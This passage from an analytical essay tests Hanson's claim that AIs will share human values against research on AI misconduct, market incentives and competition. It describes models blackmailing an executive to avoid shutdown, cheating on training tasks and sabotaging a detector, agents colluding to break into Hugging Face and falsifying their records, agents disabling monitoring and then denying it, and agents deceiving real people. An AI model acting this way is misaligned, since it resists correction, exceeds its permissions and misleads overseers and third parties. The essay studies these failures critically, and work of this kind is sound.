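Customers can correct an AI's conduct if they notice it and dislike it. They notice rude or confusing replies at once, so AI companies have good reason to prevent them. This is presumably part of why professionalism and clarity are so common in Claude's conversations. The April flattery was just as visible, but many users liked it until it became excessive.

Price-fixing fails the other condition because customers can't see it. A tourist who pays $2.15 for a bottle of water would object to a cartel but sees only the price. Economists use the term "credence quality" for a quality that buyers can't judge even after using a product, and the usual example is whether a car repair was necessary. Much of what people would want from an AI agent is a credence quality, such as not taking unauthorised shortcuts to finish a job. Competition could even make matters worse,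 because a firm that pays for honesty its customers can't see has higher costs than a rival whose product looks the same.

Developers can see more of what their models do than customers can, and this is the stronger part of Hanson's fourth premise. Andon Labs read the models' emails and private reasoning and published what it found. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Anthropic may not have made this change because of the tests, but the change suggests that a developer can improve conduct that no customer would have noticed. The lies to suppliers continued, however, and the market gives developers little reason to stop them.

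If the hospital's clerk used Opus 5.5's trick of inventing quotes on a glove supplier, the hospital would pay less for gloves. An auditor checking the invoices would find nothing wrong, since the supplier did agree to the price. Even if the purchasing manager read the emails, she might regard the invented quotes as ordinary haggling and renew the contract. Her choice would fit Hanson's second premise, that customers favour AIs that act as if they had human values, because getting a good price is a human value too. The supplier who lost money on the gloves has no say in which clerk the hospital keeps.

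## What training on tasks does to motives and conduct

An AI agent learns most of its working habits through reinforcement learning on practice tasks, before customers choose among the finished products. Many of these tasks now involve programming, research and other long jobs.

People often come to care about work they practise. Someone who became a nurse for the steady wage may, after some years on the ward, be upset by a dirty dressing on another nurse's patient. If practice affected AIs the same way, training them to fit the economy would give them something like a human motive, which would supply the mechanism that Hanson's third premise lacks. Experiments since 2025 show that what a model learns in a narrow task can change its conduct elsewhere, but the best-known ones studied tasks that rewarded bad work.

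### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions about other matters, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

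*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but presented as teaching material. In the teaching version, the assistant's code is just as dangerous, but the user asked for it and knows it is insecure.

So the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The two versions differ in what they imply about the assistant, which fits the persona selection model described earlier. A helper who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the network moves towards a malicious character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow training as eroding earlier safety training. If so, a model could lose a good character without gaining a bad one. The teaching version counts somewhat against this, because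 its code was equally insecure and should have eroded the safety training too.

The mechanism may lend some support to Hanson's view, since training on one kind of conduct affected conduct well beyond it, as his comparison with children requires. But it was the dishonesty in the work that spread. The model also still gave ordinary answers most of the time, so it had hardly acquired a consistent set of bad values.

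### Cheating on practice tasks

Companies sometimes reward cheating by accident when they train models. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied the consequences in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success when the code didn't work. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew allowed cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training.

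The model soon learned to cheat. At about the same point, its scores for several other kinds of misconduct rose sharply, although the training had never rewarded them. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its replies it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. They also gave it a job from their own project, writing a tool to detect reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

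After ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A hospital's AI purchasing clerk with the same training might answer every question about honesty perfectly and then tamper with an audit.

Giving the model permission to cheat worked better. When the instructions during training said that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why permission might matter. Suppose a network starts out giving a 5% chance to "this assistant is a bad character" and 95% to "this assistant is a good one". A bad character cheats 90% of the time whatever the instructions. A good one cheats 2% of the time when cheating is forbidden and 80% of the time when it is allowed. After one instance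 of forbidden cheating, the chance of a bad character is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.02}\approx 70\%.$$

After one instance of permitted cheating, the figure is about 6%, barely higher than at the start. Similarly, a boxer doesn't learn that he is violent from hitting people in the ring.

The 12% figure isn't an estimate for any product, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it. Permission also doesn't stop the cheating, and a hospital doesn't want a clerk that forges quotes, even one that believes it's allowed to. Still, the experiment used a real company's training tasks. It suggests that the effect of economic training on character depends partly on how the trainer describes the work, so two clerks could earn the same rewards in the same simulated hospital and develop different dispositions.

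### Invented offices

In another Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) put 16 finished models from several companies to work at a fictional firm, with access to its email. In the best-known scenario, the model had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction, and it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models still misbehaved when the researchers removed either the shutdown threat or the conflict of goals, but they almost never did when both were removed. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

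The purpose of the emails is easy to see, because the affair and the shutdown arrive together and hardly anything else in the inbox matters. The model also has few other ways to achieve its goal. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and said that they knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticised research on AI scheming more broadly for relying on anecdotes, weak controls and words that assume human-like intentions. They compared it to the studies of the 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language.

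The models' comments can support either side. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was just playing along with an obvious story. However, deciding to blackmail someone may make the model more likely to describe the scene as real, so the comparison doesn't show how believing the scene is real would affect what the model does.

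Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward don't blackmail in this evaluation. That is a large change within months, but the test was famous by then, and Anthropic's developers knew which behaviour to remove. Newer models are also better at recognising tests. Good behaviour in unstaged situations would be stronger evidence of progress.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

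In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, and hundreds of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned over six days at OpenAI.

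OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They targeted Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

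The investigators had AI models read the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label each agent's motives. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
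| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was working on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and some may be wrong. The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

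The agents seem quite close to the score-seeking clerk described earlier, who wants only high ratings, but they also spent a lot of effort on other agents' scores, which an agent concerned only with its own score wouldn't have done. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. Most of the volunteers had little to lose, because their time was nearly up or because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One with plenty of time left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

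The agents often recognized in writing that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few had ethical doubts. One declined to join because it thought the activity was malicious. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but it asked the group first and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulating a person. These doubts rarely restrained the attack itself. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

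None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six that considered it, in about 1,300 records. The agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, but their reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI tools could have missed subtler cases.

Wijk and colleagues weren't asked to study how training produced this behaviour, but they noticed one possible effect of it. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but ignored their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have taught the agents that scorers don't read it. The researchers also mention other explanations, including something the agents had read about such tests.

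Impossible tasks in training could have a similar effect. Suppose the simulated hospital asks the purchasing clerk for a drug that no supplier has. In seven of eight attempts, the clerk reports this truthfully and scores 0 because the order isn't complete. In the eighth, it alters the delivery record and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so a training method that compares each attempt with the average reinforces the forgery with a weight of 0.875 and discourages each truthful report with a weight of 0.125. If all eight attempts had been truthful, they would have scored the same and training would have changed nothing. The clerk therefore learns from such a task only when it commits fraud in some attempts, unless the trainers reward it for reporting that the order can't be filled.

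### AISI's count

AISI had a smaller incident that same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's long campaign to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

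The conditions differed from those in which customers use these models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the limits of the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed for a legitimate solution. AISI attributes the conduct mainly to persistent pursuit of the assigned goal. It can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

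Persistence is a large part of what employers want from an agent. An AI clerk that gives up after the first supplier says no is of little use, but one that never gives up may start making up customers. Persistence and dishonesty can be separated, as they are in decent salespeople, but a training score that counts only finished work rewards both.

### From tests to ordinary work

OpenAI met this difficulty in a commercial product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra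 launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a job is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was still hard to balance staying within limits against pushing through obstacles.

The decision is some evidence for Hanson's fourth premise, that makers test AIs and correct them. OpenAI found the fault before any customer did and gave up a launch because of it. But OpenAI had just spent two months explaining the Hugging Face attack, so it's unclear how it would have treated the same test results a year earlier.

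By contrast, OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, after changes that ranged from its pretraining text to the grading of its reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol, though the overview doesn't give the number of flags. These coding tasks resemble ordinary work much more closely than a hacking contest does.

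AISI's results point in the opposite direction. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in entirely simulated tests, the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than either Sol or GPT-5.5 to tamper without authorisation with software that others rely on. Both results may be right, because a model can improve in everyday coding while becoming more willing, or just more able, to act without authorisation when a hacking task gives it the opportunity.

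Models have also failed during ordinary programming work inside OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes two cases, which Rao (2026) also reported in October in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*. GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring system from a user's code because an example it was copying didn't have one, then denied doing so when the user asked. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, blocked automatic safety alerts because of an old instruction not to send messages. Over-literal reading could explain both actions, but not the denial. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether such cases are accidents or part of a pattern, and it is developing tests to find out.

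The number of known incidents has grown quickly, partly because companies have begun to look for them. OpenAI disclosed six in September under a new reporting scheme (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November. The state's attorney general says there have been at least 80 cyber incidents and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested the claims, and OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has the same problem. The published complaint does not give the total number of runs, so it does not show how common such incidents are.

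OpenAI has since given four outside groups access to its models and training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This could begin to explain how training on tasks produces such conduct, a question Wijk and colleagues had to leave out.

### Repairing the damage

Developers can also train misconduct out of a model, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI Claude could do much of this work unaided. Copies of Claude tackled ten kinds of failure one at a time, among them deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They read the research literature, proposed methods, trained other models and tested the results. Success meant closing the gap between a model's original score on safety tests and a perfect score:

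$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}.$$

Claude found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For example, training that raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 94 out of 100 closes 85% of the gap. The best methods also worked on larger models and on safety tests that Claude hadn't seen, without harming the abilities that Anthropic measured. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average. Six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, but they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

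In a test closer to real production, Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The most successful method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

These results suggest that misconduct can be corrected after an AI has learned it, which is consistent with Hanson's view that people can keep correcting AIs over a long period. The main limitation is that Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An AI clerk at a hospital would go through such training, and heavy training on restocking might undo the effect of 2,000 examples of honesty as easily as those examples undid the effect of earlier training.

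The tests also measure only behaviour, not motives. Anthropic found that the researcher agents, which were working on how to make other models behave, themselves tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records (2.4%), including by picking out favourable results. The rate is low, and Anthropic thinks it caught most cases because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning.

Developers can't count on always finding signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to try. A developer could see fewer signs of misconduct because the model behaves better, because it writes less down, or both.

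### Alien values, human vices or none

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Schneier calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The name fits because what the testers got differed from what they asked for, but it leaves open what the agents cared about, since a genie may be malicious, indifferent or just literal.

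Much of the conduct looks human. In 2016 American regulators fined Wells Fargo because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened up to about two million accounts without customers' permission. The staff were ordinary people, many of whom knew it was wrong and could see colleagues doing the same. An agent that breaks into a company because its task is impossible and its peers are doing it has much the same excuse. Even the model trained on insecure code answered like a film villain, which suggests it learned its malice from people.

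Other features of the agents' conduct are harder to find in people. Some Wells Fargo staff complained to the bank's ethics line, while no agent in the July attack told a human anything. People also rarely give up everything they have left so that strangers can learn how an exam is marked. But the agents had no families or pensions, and several couldn't see any way to reach a person. They could have done all this without a strange ultimate goal. Wijk and colleagues didn't report any agent planning beyond the test, and the agents seem to have used the access they gained as a means to pass it. This is weak evidence against the ambitious clerk, because such an agent would have had good reason to keep plans like that out of its reasoning.

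The agents may also not have had stable values at all. Giving MacDiarmid's model permission to cheat changed its behavior in unrelated tasks, and safety training improved its behavior more in conversation than at work. At Hugging Face, agents that were willing to break into a company would not send a misleading email, whereas Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a stranger. People are inconsistent too, but there are some things most won't do in any setting. Researchers have not yet shown that this is true of models trained mainly on tasks.

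The evidence so far fits familiar human vices and weakly held scruples better than it fits alien values. Nothing in it suggests that practice at a job gave the agents a human motive they had lacked, in the way that working on a ward may give a nurse one. Both the scruples and the excuses are common in human writing, and training on tasks seems mainly to have made the agents more determined to finish them.

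Such agents could fall within the human range and still fail the safety standard. Human vices are also less dangerous when they are spread unevenly among people. In a purchasing department of 500, a dishonest manager has to expect that someone will report him or refuse to go along. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for several hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Many were copies of the same model with the same weaknesses, which made them poor checks on one another.

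## What becomes of AI values once AIs do most of the work

So far, nearly all the pressure on AIs to act like people has come from people. They wrote the training text, rated the replies, set most of the practice tasks and paid for the product. If AIs come to do most of the work, many of them will mainly serve, employ and compete with one another. The hospital's AI purchasing clerk might buy gloves from an AI that runs a factory, and report to an AI manager that decides each month whether to keep it. AIs could need very different habits to fit that economy than they need to fit ours.

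Hanson makes his claim only about early AIs, so a later change in AI values wouldn't refute it. But few people would be reassured if AIs shared our values at first and lost them as they became more powerful.

### The fear that competition wears values away

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander feared that competition would eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value except winning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge took up this fear in a talk in December 2025. AIs can copy themselves quickly, so their numbers may grow until they use up all the available energy and hardware, much as Thomas Malthus expected human populations to outgrow their food. An AI that then uses any of its energy or hardware for other goals has less left for surviving and spreading.

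Even a small difference in growth rates can make AIs that help people rare over time, without any AI changing its values. Suppose some AIs put all their income into growth and increase by 10% a year, while others spend a tenth of theirs on looking after people and increase by 9%. If the two groups start out equal, the helpful AIs make up about 29% of the total after a century and 1% after five centuries.

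But AIs' views may also change. In a companion essay, Millidge imagines AIs that start out well disposed towards us and keep learning from one another. He writes that even if their views change at random, almost any change will move them away from caring about humans, because so few of the possible views favour us.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection works on anything that varies and passes on features that affect its success, and Hendrycks thinks this applies to AIs. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to keep the AIs that are best at taking over human roles and gaining power, and he thinks these AIs will often be selfish and deceptive.

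The philosopher Maarten Boudry has a good reply, which a commenter quotes under Hanson's post on Yudkowsky and Soares. Dogs also vary, inherit features and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which of them reproduce. Boudry considers AIs domesticated in the same sense. People still choose which AIs to develop and release, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by beating rival models in the wild.

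Boudry's comparison also shows what could go wrong. He calls house cats only partly domesticated, since most roam and choose their own mates. AIs would become more like cats if they designed their successors and decided which ones to use. Breeders also don't always want gentleness, and they bred some dogs to fight. Employers likewise want agents that don't give up easily, and that persistence was part of the problem in the break-ins of July 2026.

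### Millidge's case that competition creates values

Millidge doubts that fierce competition destroys everything of value, and gives plankton as an example. A great many kinds compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that an organism with a limited supply of energy can't be the best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which the more common a species becomes, the more other species gain by specialising against it. Similarly, if most AI clerks haggled in the same way, suppliers' AIs would learn to exploit it, and a clerk with different habits would do better.

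This makes it less likely that all AIs would end up identical, but they could vary greatly and still contain nothing we care about. Humans and their values are products of harsh competition, so Millidge concludes that a theory in which such competition removes all values must be wrong somewhere.

Millidge thinks competition produced these values largely because cooperation is an effective way to compete. A group whose members help one another usually beats individuals who fight alone. Friendship and affection hold such groups together, and anger makes people punish cheaters. He even defends envy, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. He sees play and curiosity as ways of exploring that any learner needs, whereas Yudkowsky regards our love of novelty for its own sake as a human peculiarity.

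People then built more abstract values, such as duty, charity and justice, on top of these drives. In Millidge's account, societies developed these values to maintain cooperation and taught them to each generation in words. He thinks a society of AIs might invent similar values, perhaps including something like liberalism, which lets people who disagree live and work together.

Millidge supports this by pointing out that pets and other animals show affection and play, so these drives aren't unique to us. But dogs and cats are mammals with brains much like ours, and they inherited a good deal from the same ancestors. He also notes that cooperation has evolved independently many times. Ants cooperate closely, but few people would call an ant colony kind, especially to neighbouring colonies. Competition may therefore produce cooperation quite reliably, but only sometimes produce what we value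 about human cooperation.

### The conditions for cooperation

Millidge gives six conditions for cooperative values to appear, and raises doubts about whether AIs will meet several of them.

| Condition | Why values depend on it | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can band together against a bully | One AI may become stronger than all the others combined |
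| Gains from trade | Both sides have a reason to deal | Two AIs with one fixed goal each may have little to offer one another |
| Cheating that others must police | Many values exist to prevent or punish it | AIs may read each other's thoughts, leaving no chance to cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Agents who cheat suffer for it later | AIs may remember better than people do |
| Communication | Agents can make agreements | AIs may exchange thoughts directly, or merge |
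| Limited computation | Simple rules save working out every case | AIs may be able to work out every case |

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how some of these conditions work. Suppose the hospital's clerk and a supplier's AI can each deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 3. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater gains 5 and the partner gains 0. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single deal, cheating earns more whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

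Now suppose that after every deal there is a chance $\delta$ that the two will meet again, and that each refuses ever to deal honestly again with a partner that has cheated it. Staying honest earns 3 per deal, for an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$. Cheating earns 5 once and then 1 per deal, or $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$ in total. Honesty does at least as well when

$$\delta\ge\frac{5-3}{5-1}=\frac12.$$

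If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating 14. If it is 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

This assumes that the victim always notices. If it notices each act of cheating with probability $q$, the chance of meeting again has to be at least $1/(1+q)$. If it notices one act in ten, that is about 0.91. Andon Labs caught Claude Opus 5.5 inventing quotes from other suppliers. A supplier might never discover this sort of cheating, so repeated dealing would do little to discourage it.

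Unequal power is worse for honesty. Suppose the clerk buys for a hospital chain so large that a supplier it cheats can't afford to punish it, so the clerk still gains 3 from every later deal. Cheating then earns 2 more than honesty, however often they expect to meet. In the formula, the 1 becomes a 3, so the required chance rises to $(5-3)/(5-3)=1$, or certainty. If the supplier can punish the clerk enough to reduce its gain from each later deal to 2, the required chance is two thirds.

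Millidge recommends forgiving tit-for-tat, a milder strategy than permanent punishment. An agent using it starts by cooperating, then mostly copies its partner's last move, but sometimes cooperates even after its partner cheats. This lets two agents recover from a misunderstanding. He calls the strategy optimal, but that is too strong because the best strategy depends on the partner. An agent that knows its partner will always cheat does best by always cheating too.

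Both agents in this example care only about their own gains. They may deal honestly for years without valuing honesty, so the game alone doesn't show that honest conduct leads to honest values. Millidge uses his condition about computation to explain how values could arise. People can't work out the consequences of every possible theft, so they adopt simple rules such as "thou shalt not steal", and he regards our values as such rules. An AI with enough computing power might skip the rules and keep calculating when to cheat. He adds that the best time might be never, in which case much of civilisation would look the same. But a clerk that was still calculating could start cheating as soon as it expected to gain from it.

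Better memory and communication could instead make AIs more cooperative than we are. Millidge suggests that ancient Egypt never grew into a world empire because a pharaoh had to send generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Many AIs might even join into one larger mind, though some parts might start reproducing for their own benefit, which he compares to cancer. He thinks such a mind might have fairly good values by our standards, because it would need values that appealed to the minds joining it.

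But an AI looking for partners needs to appeal only to those it wants to join. Millidge recognizes that people might be left out. He says he doesn't really have good answers, but he suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part. He also wants as many AIs as possible to share our aims, so that they can band together against the few that don't. During the attack on Hugging Face, however, most of the agents in contact worked together to join the attack.

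### Whether the cooperation would include people

One reader replied to Millidge that AIs might well develop counterparts of trust, affection and play, but these aren't what people fear losing. The reader saw no good reason to be confident that the affection would extend to humans, or even to machines capable of enjoying anything. Corporations have identities and reputations and can keep agreements, which is useful to us. But the reader doesn't care about a corporation for its own sake, and would regard a world containing only corporations as dead.

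I think this is the most serious objection to Millidge's hope. His argument explains why agents come to value those whose help they need and whose revenge they fear. AIs might value us in this way while they depend on people to build power stations and renew contracts. As this dependence weakens, an AI loses less when people refuse to deal with it, and its gain after cheating them rises from 1 towards 3. People would then be in the position of the small supplier. AIs could be loyal and fair to one another and still treat humans much as we treat wild animals, with occasional kindness but not as partners.

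Some human values extend to those who can't help or harm us. People look after strangers' children, dying patients and injured birds. Such concern may have begun as part of cooperation and then spread, and AIs' concern might spread the same way. AIs may also have already picked it up from human writing, as the earlier evidence suggests. But competition would do little to preserve that concern.

### Values that are expensive to have

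In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether good values could be outcompeted even if engineers learned to make AIs pursue whatever goals we give them. He doesn't think people need to stay competitive as workers for their values to guide the work. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the work, but you chose its purpose because you care about them. In the same way, AIs might do all the work while people chose its purpose according to their own values.

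Competition could still go badly in two ways, which Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't adequately distinguish. The first is like an arms race, where both countries would prefer smaller arsenals but neither dares to cut its own. Both would gain from an agreement, which better technology may make easier to enforce. Millidge's case for cooperation applies well here. The second is that some agents may have values that make them better competitors, and these agents would have no reason to agree to stop competing.

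Carlsmith gives the example of a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If it were racing through space against an AI that works for people, it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser in the same race would want to save the galaxy's matter for paperclips, so it and the AI working for people could agree not to waste it.

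The usual reply is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works, then use what they gain for the things they care about. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If it holds, the helpful AIs in the growth example could keep up by reinvesting everything for 500 years and looking after people afterwards. But most of the people need care sooner than that.

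Carlsmith lists other strategies that good agents might be unable to copy. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal, or win by methods that cause great suffering, and they may have fragile human bodies to protect. They may also spend time and effort checking that their successors still share their values, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks. Hanson expects AIs to pass on the features we gave them, but the AIs most careful to do so may grow more slowly because of these checks.

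Locusts might not win, or even exist. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defending territory in space is easier than attacking it, in which case agents with good values could keep what they had. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is less confident that physics favors defense. He also thinks ordinary competition puts some pressure on agents to become more locust-like, because an agent that wants power for its own sake may work harder for it than one that wants it for something else.

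He thinks a world shaped by locusts might still have some value. The locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any intelligent agent that reflects on itself is conscious. Such a world might also be as varied as nature is now. He is more doubtful that it would contain love, since a competitive agent has reason to be nice to useful partners but not to the weak. He compares the possible result to wild nature, which people already have mixed feelings about.

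Preventing such competition would require forbidding certain kinds of agents or limiting their growth. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and recalls the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to stop every such agent could also become a tyranny or end all growth and learning. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control.

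### Why institutions serve people

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the effect of the systems' dependence on people because nobody has seen a society without it.

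In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. You can buy coffee in most towns because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because you earn money to spend on it. If AIs took over most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that kept people closely involved in its decisions would lose business to faster rivals that didn't.

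States have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights, and that even autocrats have had to keep enough people cooperative. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI officials and weapons would need its citizens much less. Oil states are a rough comparison. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited from it. In Equatorial Guinea, a family that already held power has grown rich while many people remain poor. Institutions can keep serving people the state doesn't need, but they seem more likely to do so if they were strong beforehand.

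Cultures have depended on people too. A set of beliefs that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them. If AIs can preserve and spread an idea, it can survive without being good for any humans. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and developers trained later models on text that included Sydney. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. So AIs can pass features on to later AIs, as Hanson expects, including features that nobody meant to give them.

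In the milder version of this future, people become richer while losing influence. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AIs control the rest. If people's wealth grows by 2% a year and AIs' by 10%, then after 50 years people are about 2.7 times as rich but own only about 17% of the total. In the harsher version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford the necessities. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to prevent, since a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws that protect them.

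Hanson himself expects some of this. In his April essay for Quillette, he divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. Nearly everyone today is in the third group. As AIs become more valuable, he expects the first two groups to grow richer relative to the third. If the change came suddenly, most people would lose their ability to earn a living and might starve without charity. He recommends insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of AIs and the things they need.

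Insurance would help with poverty, but a policy is only as reliable as the courts and governments that enforce it. Hanson thinks competing groups will keep respecting property because each fears being robbed next. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that the institutions that protect property would gradually stop working for people who own little and do no work. Hanson also accepts that people might no longer have a central role in running civilisation, which Kulveit and colleagues would consider a catastrophe if it became permanent.

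They argue that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this. If the hospital's owners intend to maximise profit, for example, an obedient clerk will help them do so even when patients can no longer pay. A clerk that cared about patients might object. Hanson's inference therefore matters more in an economy run by AIs, because once institutions no longer need people, it would help a great deal if the AIs inside them cared about people anyway. But competition would give the hospital a reason to replace a clerk that objected.

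### Drift with or without AI

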